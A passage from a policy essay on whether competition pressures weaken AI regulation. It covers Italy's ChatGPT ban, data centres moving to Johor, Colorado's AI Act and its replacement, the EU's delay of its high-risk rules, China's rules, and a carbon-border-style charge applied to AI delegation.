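Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU, according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*. The relevant duties cover the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's, so Apple withheld the product roughly where the law applied. This pattern supports Apple's claim that the law was the reason, but a company trying to turn customers against the law would have withheld the product in the same places. Apple also held Siri AI back in China while it worked through local requirements.

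Regulation can deprive users of a product, but a firm that withholds one isn't evading the rules. Europeans who can't get an AI assistant delegate less to AI. That is more restraint than legislators asked for, since neither privacy law nor competition law aims to stop people using assistants. Euronews (2025) argues that Americans use the head start to build new products into their work. It puts the usual European delay for major technology launches at three to five months, though it doesn't attribute every delay to regulation. A software developer might well lose business in that time, but most companies took years to reorganize around earlier computers, so a chatbot that arrives ten weeks late probably does them little harm.

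Nearly 60% of small European technology firms and 44% of small American ones told The App Association, a trade group with an interest in the issue, that regulation had delayed their product development (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). If both groups of firms reported accurately, stricter European rules might explain the difference of about 16 percentage points, but not the whole 60%.

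### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT because OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. Users in Italy lost access, while those in France and Austria kept it. Two economists at Monash University used this difference to measure how a sudden ban affects people's work. They examined GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

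*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of this research, attracted attention for its finding that Italy's ChatGPT ban cut Italian developers' output by about 50% for two business days. It compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. The 50% is the fall in the chance that a user would publish a release, meaning a finished version of a program, on a given day, and it applies only to users who listed an employer or other organization on their profile. Those users' total activity and two broader measures of their output showed no significant change, and users without an affiliation showed no effect on any measure.

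Releases are also rare. The sample included about 960 Italians with an affiliation, and about 2.4% of such users published a release on an average day. Over two days, roughly 46 user-days with a release would be expected, so the widely cited 50% drop means about 23 fewer. The drop could be real, but it is a small basis for claims about a national economy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They added Spain, expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users, and compared the four working days before the ban with the first four after the weekend. This time they counted releases together with other kinds of output and found no significant effect on overall output.

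Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest ChatGPT may have given beginners faulty code whose errors they couldn't spot, or distracted them.

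These results are also uncertain. When researchers test many outcomes, some will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the improvement in beginners' accepted changes remained strong, but the rise in their output was significant only at a looser threshold and on only one of three measures. The fall in issues closed by experienced users no longer met even that threshold. Account age is also a crude measure of skill, and four days is too short to show what a lasting ban would do. Citing only the 50% figure leaves out most of the first paper's results and the larger study that replaced it.

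Both papers found the same signs of evasion. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first Monday of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than the estimated level without the ban. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, but barely changed through ordinary ones.

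So some Italians got around the ban within days, but the data can't show how many. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, without evading the ban. Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices. Under a rule such as the one on insurance claims, an adjuster who wanted to consult a banned chatbot would have to get past her employer, which could lose its licence if she succeeded.

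The authority imposed the ban to change how OpenAI treated personal data, not to stop Italians from using chatbots for good. Reuters' *OpenAI to stay in Europe, says CEO* (2023) noted that ChatGPT came back online in late April after the company introduced new privacy measures. Italy had obtained concessions from a foreign company in about four weeks, even though some of its residents evaded the ban throughout.

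### Data centres in Singapore and Johor

Physical relocation is easier to see than VPN use, and the usual example is the shift of data centres from Singapore to the Malaysian state of Johor. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and by 2020 its existing ones were using about 7% of its electricity. It ended the pause in January 2022 but continued to ration approvals, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four applicants. Johor's data-centre capacity rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024, according to the market-research firm DC Byte. That figure includes projects under construction or only planned, so the capacity in operation was much smaller.

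Some of this growth was surely leakage, since Johor is close enough to serve customers in Singapore with almost no delay. But Singapore's entire stock of data centres, built up over decades, was only about 1,400 megawatts, so a pause of about three years can hardly have displaced almost that much capacity. Johor also had cheap land and power, and most of its boom came after the pause ended, when demand for AI was rising everywhere and Chinese companies were looking for computing power abroad. The leakage rate cannot be calculated because no record exists of how much Singapore would have approved without the pause.

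Whether the pause worked also depends on its purpose. Singapore wanted to limit the demand on its land and electricity, and a data centre in Johor uses neither. If it had wanted its residents to use less AI, the pause would have failed, because they can use AI hosted in Johor as easily as AI hosted at home. In 2024 Johor set up a committee to vet data centres too, and within months it had rejected nearly 30% of applications, partly to protect Johor's water and power supplies.

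American towns have begun to impose similar pauses. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data-centre applications for a year, after residents' opposition led a developer to withdraw a large project. Developers can usually look for another site in the same country when a town turns them away, so local pauses provide little evidence about foreign competition, and a national pause would be a better test.

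### Training a model abroad

A company can also train its model under another country's law without moving its offices or customers. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, over the use of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim that the training infringed British copyright, because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

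Getty still argued that Stability had in effect imported an infringing copy by offering the model to British users. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model did not store the pictures. Getty won only a limited trade-mark claim, over early versions of the model that reproduced its watermarks. Under this ruling, a company can train a model abroad in a way that British copyright law might forbid in Britain, then offer it to British users. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy, and a reversal would close much of this gap in copyright protection.

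The case doesn't show that Stability trained abroad to escape British law. Large clusters of AI chips were easier to rent in the United States, and Stability might have used them regardless of the law. OpenAI told the British government, in a submission that Abiri quotes, that companies decide where to train based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". OpenAI was arguing for looser copyright rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress the legal factors, but it still listed cost.

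Training is unusually easy to move because a company does it once for all its customers and can do it far from any of them. A rule that covers only training on a legislature's own territory therefore does little to restrain how companies train models, so the legislature needs one that applies when a company sells the model.

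## How legislatures responded to the competition argument

Since 2024, American, European and Chinese authorities have passed, weakened or delayed enough AI laws to show whether the fear of losing companies or a technological lead affected their decisions.

### Attempts to override the American states

After the House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, the Senate version made it a condition of federal funding. States that regulated AI companies heavily would have been denied access to $500 million for AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz led the effort, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the measure.

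That vote makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* credits three Republicans, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson, with blocking the proposal. Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz before abandoning it. Once the measure had no chance of passing, Cruz voted to remove it too. The main objection had little to do with China. In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, summed it up as "you can't preempt something with nothing".

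President Trump then asked Congress to put preemption in the annual defence bill, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republican leaders dropped that plan in December 2025 because Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed it.

On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them. But only Congress can preempt state law, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department's list had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

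The White House sent Congress a nonbinding framework for legislation in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from acting against the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*), but left states free to protect children and enforce general consumer law. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation could displace a law like Colorado's AI act, which the state had repealed seven weeks earlier (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

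Supporters of preemption also make an economic case. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills.

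The most serious proposal in Congress would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for federal requirements on developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but let them regulate how people use it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

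Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced in July, it would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan released an outline that would instead make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would stand under the outline but not under the bill as introduced.

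*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November. But Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. At a debate on December 1, a Republican state legislator from Utah, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law soon (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). After four attempts in 18 months, the argument about China had not persuaded Congress to pass a preemption statute.

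### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado retreated from an AI law it had already passed. In 2024 Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of its Senate, worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states could copy. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto his state's version just as Colorado's neared its final votes. Rodriguez went ahead with his bill alone.

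Colorado's AI Act covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and education. Companies could delegate these decisions to AI but were responsible for the results. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess each system's effects every year, tell people when AI was involved and offer them an appeal. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

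Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but said he worried about its effect on the industry. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that within four weeks about 200 technology executives and investors had demanded changes. One of them, Dan Caruso, said the law would cut off investment in the state. Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself then promised in a letter to revise it (State of Colorado, 2024). They cited the risk of high costs, lost jobs and difficulty raising capital, and said a patchwork of state laws would burden small companies, but did not mention China.

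Negotiations failed in 2025, and legislators used an August special session to postpone the start of Colorado's AI law from February to June 2026. The head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had warned that amendments under discussion would give Colorado a liability system that no other state had, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Governor Polis backed the federal moratorium, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*.

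In October 2025 Polis appointed an 18-person group to draft a new version of the law. The group's meetings were partly closed to the public, in a format similar to one the Chamber had proposed, according to Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). The group published a unanimous proposal on March 17, 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, arguing that the act violated its freedom of speech, was too vague, treated people unequally and regulated conduct outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices. In its complaint, xAI also said Colorado was putting its own preferences ahead of "American AI dominance" (quoted in KUNC, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on April 24. One of its officials said that success in the AI race depended on removing such laws,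 but the department's legal claim was that the act violated equal protection by pushing companies to discriminate by race and sex.

Three days later, Weiser agreed not to enforce the act until the court had ruled on a request by xAI to block it. Both sides had agreed to the court order, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) explains, and no judge had decided whether the act was constitutional. Some accounts mistakenly describe this as a court blocking the law.

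Rodriguez introduced the replacement on May 1. It passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law removed the yearly assessments, the duty to prevent discrimination and most reporting to the attorney general. Businesses must still tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them. People harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", though the bill as introduced required that review only where it was commercially reasonable.

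The replacement therefore weakened AI testing more than it weakened the role of people. But human review happens only if someone is refused and asks for it. Under such a rule, an insurer could let software decide every claim and employ a few adjusters to handle complaints.

The timing suggests that local businesses did the most to bring about this change. The promise to revise the act came 22 months before xAI sued, and the group published its proposal three weeks before the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but so did the act's approaching start date. Federal pressure is harder to rule out. Holland & Knight note that the December order singled out Colorado's act, though Polis had appointed the group two months before that order.

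Competition with China seems to have played a small role. The governor's office said the new law would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). It presumably had other American states in mind as competitors. Officials may have had reasons they left out of letters and press releases, but a Democratic governor trying to justify weakening a consumer law would have had little reason to hide a concern about national security.

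Several groups that usually oppose business lobbyists supported the replacement too. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado among the bill's supporters, alongside the state's technology association. A coalition that included labour unions called the bill a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey said it did "nowhere near enough", but voted for it because he preferred some regulation to none.

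The lobbying continued after the law passed. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to wait at least 12 months after publishing its detailed rules before enforcing them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser's office kept the start date of January 1, 2027, but said it would concentrate on egregious and intentional violations.

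### States that passed laws anyway

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models and be able to shut them down. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. He vetoed another bill that autumn, calling it too broad. It would have directly limited delegation to AI by requiring a person to review decisions to discipline or dismiss workers.

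New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, about a week after Trump threatened states with lawsuits in an executive order. But she had negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and reduced the maximum penalties.

According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and Trahan's office said in September that the federal bill would replace all three. Illinois also limits delegation directly. In August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium, the state prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions. Therapists can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records.

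In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026, two years after threatening to veto a bill that closely resembled Colorado's. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked him to veto the 2026 law, warning of fragmented regulation. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, employers have had to say in certain layoff notices whether AI played a part. This doesn't stop companies from replacing people, but it gives unions and legislators information they would need to respond.

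States passed these laws despite the competition argument, though many of the laws mainly require disclosure. A company can comply with a disclosure law without changing how much it delegates, which may be why opponents fight such laws less hard.

### What Europe delayed

The EU's Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. The postponed rules include one of Europe's main limits on delegation to AI, the requirement that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and override its output.

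It also added a ban to the Act, effective from December 2026, on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added the ban after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualized images of real women and children.

The European Commission justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late and that some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It also presented the change as part of a plan to cut the cost of regulation and make Europe more competitive, in line with the Draghi report.

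The Commission had a real practical reason for the delay, but it already knew about the problem in July 2025, when more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman said then that there would be no pause and no grace period. The Commission proposed the delay four months later. In the meantime, Draghi had called for postponing the high-risk rules, and the companies' complaint had gained support among member states.

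American pressure grew over the same months. In August 2025 the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and days later Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules harmed American companies. In November, five days after the Commission proposed the delay, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. The Commission insisted that those rules were not part of the trade negotiations, and its official reasons for the Omnibus do not include tariffs.

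It is hard to know how much the threats mattered. Much of the American anger was about competition and online platform laws, which the Omnibus did not change. But a tariff threat works differently from the competition in the race models. A European steelmaker can lose sales because of an AI rule it has never had to follow, so a tariff threat can put pressure on rules for sheltered uses of AI as easily as on rules for exposed ones.

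In November 2025 the Commission also proposed loosening the privacy rule that the EU's highest court had applied to SCHUFA's credit scores. Under the proposal, a company could use an automated decision to enter into a contract even if a person could have made that decision. For lending, this might matter more than the delay, because it would change a rule that already applied.

Neither Colorado nor the EU had first-hand evidence of what its rules would cost, because Colorado's act never took effect and European companies had not yet had to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems. Both legislatures acted on forecasts, many of them from the companies that would have had to pay.

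### China's own rules

China has had binding rules on automated decisions since November 2021, when its Personal Information Protection Law took effect. This weakens the argument that restraint would hand China the lead. If an automated decision significantly affects someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The wording resembles that of the European rule behind the SCHUFA case.

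Later Chinese rules cover particular uses of AI. Since 2022, companies have had to let people turn off personalized recommendations, and delivery platforms have had to protect workers' rights when software allocates orders and sets pay. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court said that AI could assist judges but must not decide cases. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to meet security and content requirements, and since September 2025 they have also had to label what it generates.

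On July 15, 2026, rules took effect for services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with their users. The December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have an employee take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Requiring an employee to take over limits delegation, because companies must employ people for conversations that software could continue on its own.

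China has also protected some workers from automation. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicized an arbitration ruling that a company had acted unlawfully by dismissing a man because AI now did his job. The company should first have tried to retrain or reassign him.

These rules do not make China cautious about AI in general. The 2023 measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model, or use one internally, without following them. Many of the rules also serve censorship by forbidding content that threatens the Communist Party's control, which adds to a Chinese developer's costs without protecting anyone from machine decisions. China's cabinet included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan.

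Chinese voters cannot remove the officials who write or ignore the country's AI rules, and the courts answer to the Communist Party, so the rules are not a democratic restraint. They still impose costs on the Chinese companies that American legislators fear. An American state that required human review of some automated decisions would be adopting a protection that Chinese law already provides on paper, though it is unclear how often people in China manage to use it.

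### Foreign rivals or local lobbying

American states' decisions on AI were nearly the reverse of what would be expected if foreign competition had driven them. California, New York and Illinois imposed new duties on frontier developers, who are exposed to that competition, while Colorado removed duties that applied mostly to local decisions in sheltered areas such as housing and schools.

The number of businesses affected explains this better. Colorado's act reached employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals across the state, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies. The frontier laws apply to a handful of developers, most of which already published safety plans voluntarily. California's 2024 frontier bill would have required more than that. The industry fought it hard, and the governor vetoed it.

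Colorado's retreat therefore fits ordinary lobbying, in which competition with other states was one of the most effective arguments. "Defection" better describes what the White House wanted, but Congress has so far declined to force it on the states. Europe's delay is harder to classify because late standards, business lobbying and fear of falling behind were all reasons for delay. Illinois's ban on AI therapy is the clearest example of a limit on delegation that remained in place. The frontier laws also remained in place, though they restrain developers only lightly.

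A federal minimum standard could relieve the pressure on states like Colorado, since no state could attract companies with weaker rules. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez asked for a national framework in their 2024 letter. But the FRONTIER Act would set a minimum only for frontier developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Act leaves states to regulate businesses that use AI. A state that wanted people rather than AI to make decisions about jobs, loans or insurance claims would still have to act without knowing whether its neighbours would follow.

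## Border adjustments and market-access conditions

A state that cannot make its rivals adopt a rule can still apply the rule to what they sell on its territory. It can impose a border adjustment, which charges importers as much as the rule costs domestic producers. Or it can set a market-access condition, which every product or service sold or used there must meet, including those from abroad. For example, a country might license foreign insurers only if a person, rather than an AI system, decides their customers' claims.

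The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is the most developed border adjustment. This charge on imports is replacing the EU's free carbon allowances and took full effect in January 2026.

### How the carbon charge works

CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. For most of these goods, it exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes a year. The European Commission's report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) estimates that this threshold exempts about 90% of importers, while CBAM still covers 99% of the emissions.

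Importers declare the embedded emissions of their goods, meaning the greenhouse gases released in making them. Within the EU, regulators measure a whole factory's emissions, but they have no authority over foreign factories. The Commission therefore assigns emissions to each tonne of product according to how the producer made it. Importers can declare measured figures that an independent verifier has checked, or use the Commission's default values, which S&P Global's *Inside CBAM's first year* (2026) describes as "punishing".

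Importers have to surrender one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The certificate price follows the EU's allowance auctions and was €82.32 in the third quarter of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*. Importers get credit for carbon prices paid abroad, including in China, India and Turkey. The credit covers only what the producer actually paid after free allowances and refunds, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*.

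Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel with embedded emissions of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, or 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in total. Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide and costs €80. The producer has already paid a carbon price at home of €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or €40,000, which is the price of 500 certificates. The importer therefore owes 1,500 certificates instead of 2,000, and they cost €120,000.

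The charge for 2026 is far smaller because European steelmakers still get most of their allowances free, and importers get a matching deduction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) calculates the deduction by multiplying the tonnage by a benchmark based on efficient European plants, a phase-in factor and a correction factor. The phase-in factor for 2026 is 97.5%, so if the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes and the correction factor is 1, the deduction is 1,365 certificates and the importer owes only 135, or €10,800. The phase-in factor falls to 51.5% in 2030, when the charge on the same steel would be about €62,000, and reaches zero in 2034.

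### The first year

No one has paid for certificates under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) yet, because they go on sale on February 1, 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The first declarations are due by September 30 (Oral, 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*). Trade figures for 2026 therefore show, at most, how companies reacted to charges they expected.

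EU steel imports fell by 5% in the first half of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EUROFER*, which summarizes figures from the European steel industry's association. Their share of EU steel consumption fell from a record 37% in the last quarter of 2025 to 23% in the next quarter. Importers may have stocked up to avoid the charge, although S&P Global saw no strong evidence of this in shipping data in January. They had another reason to hurry, because the Commission had proposed in October 2025 to cut tariff-free steel quotas by almost half and double the tariff on imports above the quotas to 50%.

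Carbon costs can't have been the main influence on where the steel came from. Imports rose by 40% from China and 70% from Indonesia, where steelmakers rely heavily on coal, and fell by 16% from Turkey, where most steel comes from cleaner electric furnaces. However, Ukrainian producers reported losing more than 1.1 million tonnes of export orders in the first quarter, and SMM's *CBAM weighs on Ukrainian steel exports in early implementation phase* (2026) attributes this loss to the new mechanism.

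Company-level data are more informative. The Commission's report cites a study by Gian Luca Vriz and colleagues of Indian steel exporters, covering the period when importers had to report emissions but not pay for them. Exporters with emissions near or below the EU average kept their sales steady and raised prices by 2–3%, while high-emission exporters' prices fell by about 9%. European buyers seem to have started favouring cleaner suppliers before the charge began.

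But a buyer can switch to cleaner steel without anyone producing less of the dirty kind. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), a report for the climate group Sandbag, estimates that Chinese goods would incur €1,385 million a year in charges once the phase-in ends, but only €303 million if China reserved its cleanest output for Europe. China could do this fairly easily, since the exports that CBAM covers are only 0.8% of its flat steel production.

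Producers can also avoid a charge on steel by exporting goods made of steel. On December 1, 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that steel and aluminium make up almost 80% of these products on average, and that the value of the imports covered would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion.

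The credit for foreign carbon prices may matter more in the long run than the charge. If the steelmaker's government raised its own price from €20 to €80, the company would pay the same total, but its own government would collect all of it. In Modern Ghana's *EU carbon border tax redraws rules for trade in carbon-heavy goods*, an emissions-trading specialist says that China has expanded its carbon pricing and Turkey has launched a scheme after years of preparation. A trade lawyer quoted there adds that CBAM was not the only cause.

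### What an AI charge would measure

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so the EU can put one price on it. There is no comparable unit for delegating decisions to AI. Computing power is a poor measure because a large model may use more of it to draft one letter than a small model uses to refuse a thousand loans. Counting automated decisions would give a parking fine the same weight as a cancer diagnosis.

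Basing the charge on the cost of human labour looks more promising. Suppose the insurance rule requires domestic companies to give each claim 12 minutes of an adjuster's time, at €40 an hour. That costs €8, so the government charges foreign insurers €8 for each claim they settle by software. Suppose another foreign insurer employs adjusters at €5 an hour and spends €1 a claim. Charging it the remaining €7 would penalize low wages rather than automation. Charging it nothing would be fairer, but the government would then have to find out whether those adjusters really decide the claims, which it would also need to know to enforce a direct requirement.

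Collecting a border charge would be easier than setting its rate. The EU already makes foreign sellers of digital services pay value-added tax where their customers live. The charge would probably have to be a tax of this kind, because World Trade Organization (WTO) members promised in 1998 not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions and kept renewing that promise for more than 25 years.

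A charge also lets a company automate the decision if it pays. That might suit a government that wants to protect adjusters' jobs, but one that wants residents to get a decision from a person would do better with a requirement that covers everything sold locally.

### Checking who made a decision

Inspectors can test an imported toy for lead without seeing the factory. They can also test whether a chatbot identifies itself as a machine, or whether a scoring system treats men and women differently. Finished work tells them much less about whether a person or an AI produced it. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, then withdrew it within six months. Later detectors are better, but they rely on style, and a decision that reads "approved, €3,400" is too short to have any.

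Carbon verifiers face a similar problem, since clean and dirty steel can look identical. But they can check fuel bills, and chemistry limits how little a given furnace can emit. Working hours offer a roughly equivalent check on human review. If a foreign contractor has 50 adjusters who each work 160 hours a month, they work 480,000 minutes in total. If they deliver 100,000 assessments in that month, they spend at most 4.8 minutes on the average one. Payroll records can expose the worst rubber-stamping this way, but they can't identify an adjuster who spends four minutes on an assessment and simply accepts the software's answer.

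Regulators can enforce a human-decision requirement without access to servers abroad, because the company selling the service needs a local licence. They can require the company to name the adjuster responsible for each claim and have that person explain the decision to the customer on request. They can also submit test claims with deliberate errors and see whether anyone notices.

Governments have the most control over services they buy themselves. A public hospital that buys scan reports from a foreign company can require a named radiologist to write each one, and the hospital can inspect the records and stop paying if the company cheats. Public authorities in the EU spend about 14% of the bloc's GDP on purchases, and the WTO's agreement on government procurement lets buyers specify both the characteristics of what they buy and how the supplier produces it. Procurement rules suit welfare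 offices, courts and schools, but they don't apply to private insurers. A government can also use its buying power to remove limits on AI, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act covers AI systems outside the EU when their output is used in the EU, partly so that companies can't escape its rules by outsourcing work. Its preamble gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign contractor who uses a high-risk system. If an employer in Lyon sends job applications to a recruiter in Manila whose software ranks the candidates, the Act covers the recruiter, even if nobody has sold the software in Europe.

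The EU AI Act's rules for foreign systems whose output is used in the EU could be difficult to enforce. Foreign developers must appoint an EU representative before they sell a high-risk system there, but a recruiter in Manila might sell an employer in Lyon only its system's rankings of job applicants. Regulators can easily reach the employer, which may not legally count as the user of a system that someone else runs. The Act also does little to restrict goods whose producers use AI. A foreign toy factory that uses AI to hire its workers can probably export to Europe freely, because its customers receive toys and not the output of an AI system.

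The Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting copyright holders who opt out of text and data mining. Its preamble says that this applies wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe from laxer copyright rules abroad. That would cover much of what fell outside British law in the Getty case. But copyright law normally applies only within the jurisdiction that made it, and a preamble can guide judges but cannot create duties of its own. The EU's courts have yet to decide whether the obligation covers training done outside the EU.

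### When a local rule spreads

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules in a large market can raise standards elsewhere. California set tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers wanted to sell there, so they built cleaner cars, and other states later adopted California's limits. Vogel called this the California effect. Companies that already meet a strict standard lose little if their other markets adopt it, and may gain an advantage over competitors that don't meet it yet.

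Exhaust is a property of the car, so any government can test it. Vogel expected a weaker effect from rules about how companies make things, because a factory that cuts its pollution only raises its costs. A higher authority can also stop rules from spreading. In 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission for California's newest car rules, and California sued.

Anu Bradford, a law professor, argued similarly in a 2012 article and her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies may follow EU rules worldwide if five conditions hold. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. And companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat the EU differently from other markets, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

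AI services meet some of these conditions. The EU has about 450 million people, and they don't move abroad to use a chatbot. But companies can train their models elsewhere. Several member states were also late in appointing authorities to enforce the AI Act, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a company can switch features on or off by customer location, as Apple and Meta did when they withheld products from Europe.

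How easily a company can apply different standards in different markets depends on the requirement it faces. If a safety test costs €5 million per model, a developer that sells the same model everywhere pays this once and saves nothing by ignoring the results outside the EU. But if human review costs €4 per decision, a lender that makes 10 million decisions a year outside the EU would pay another €40 million a year to review those too, so it has a strong reason to let software make them without review.

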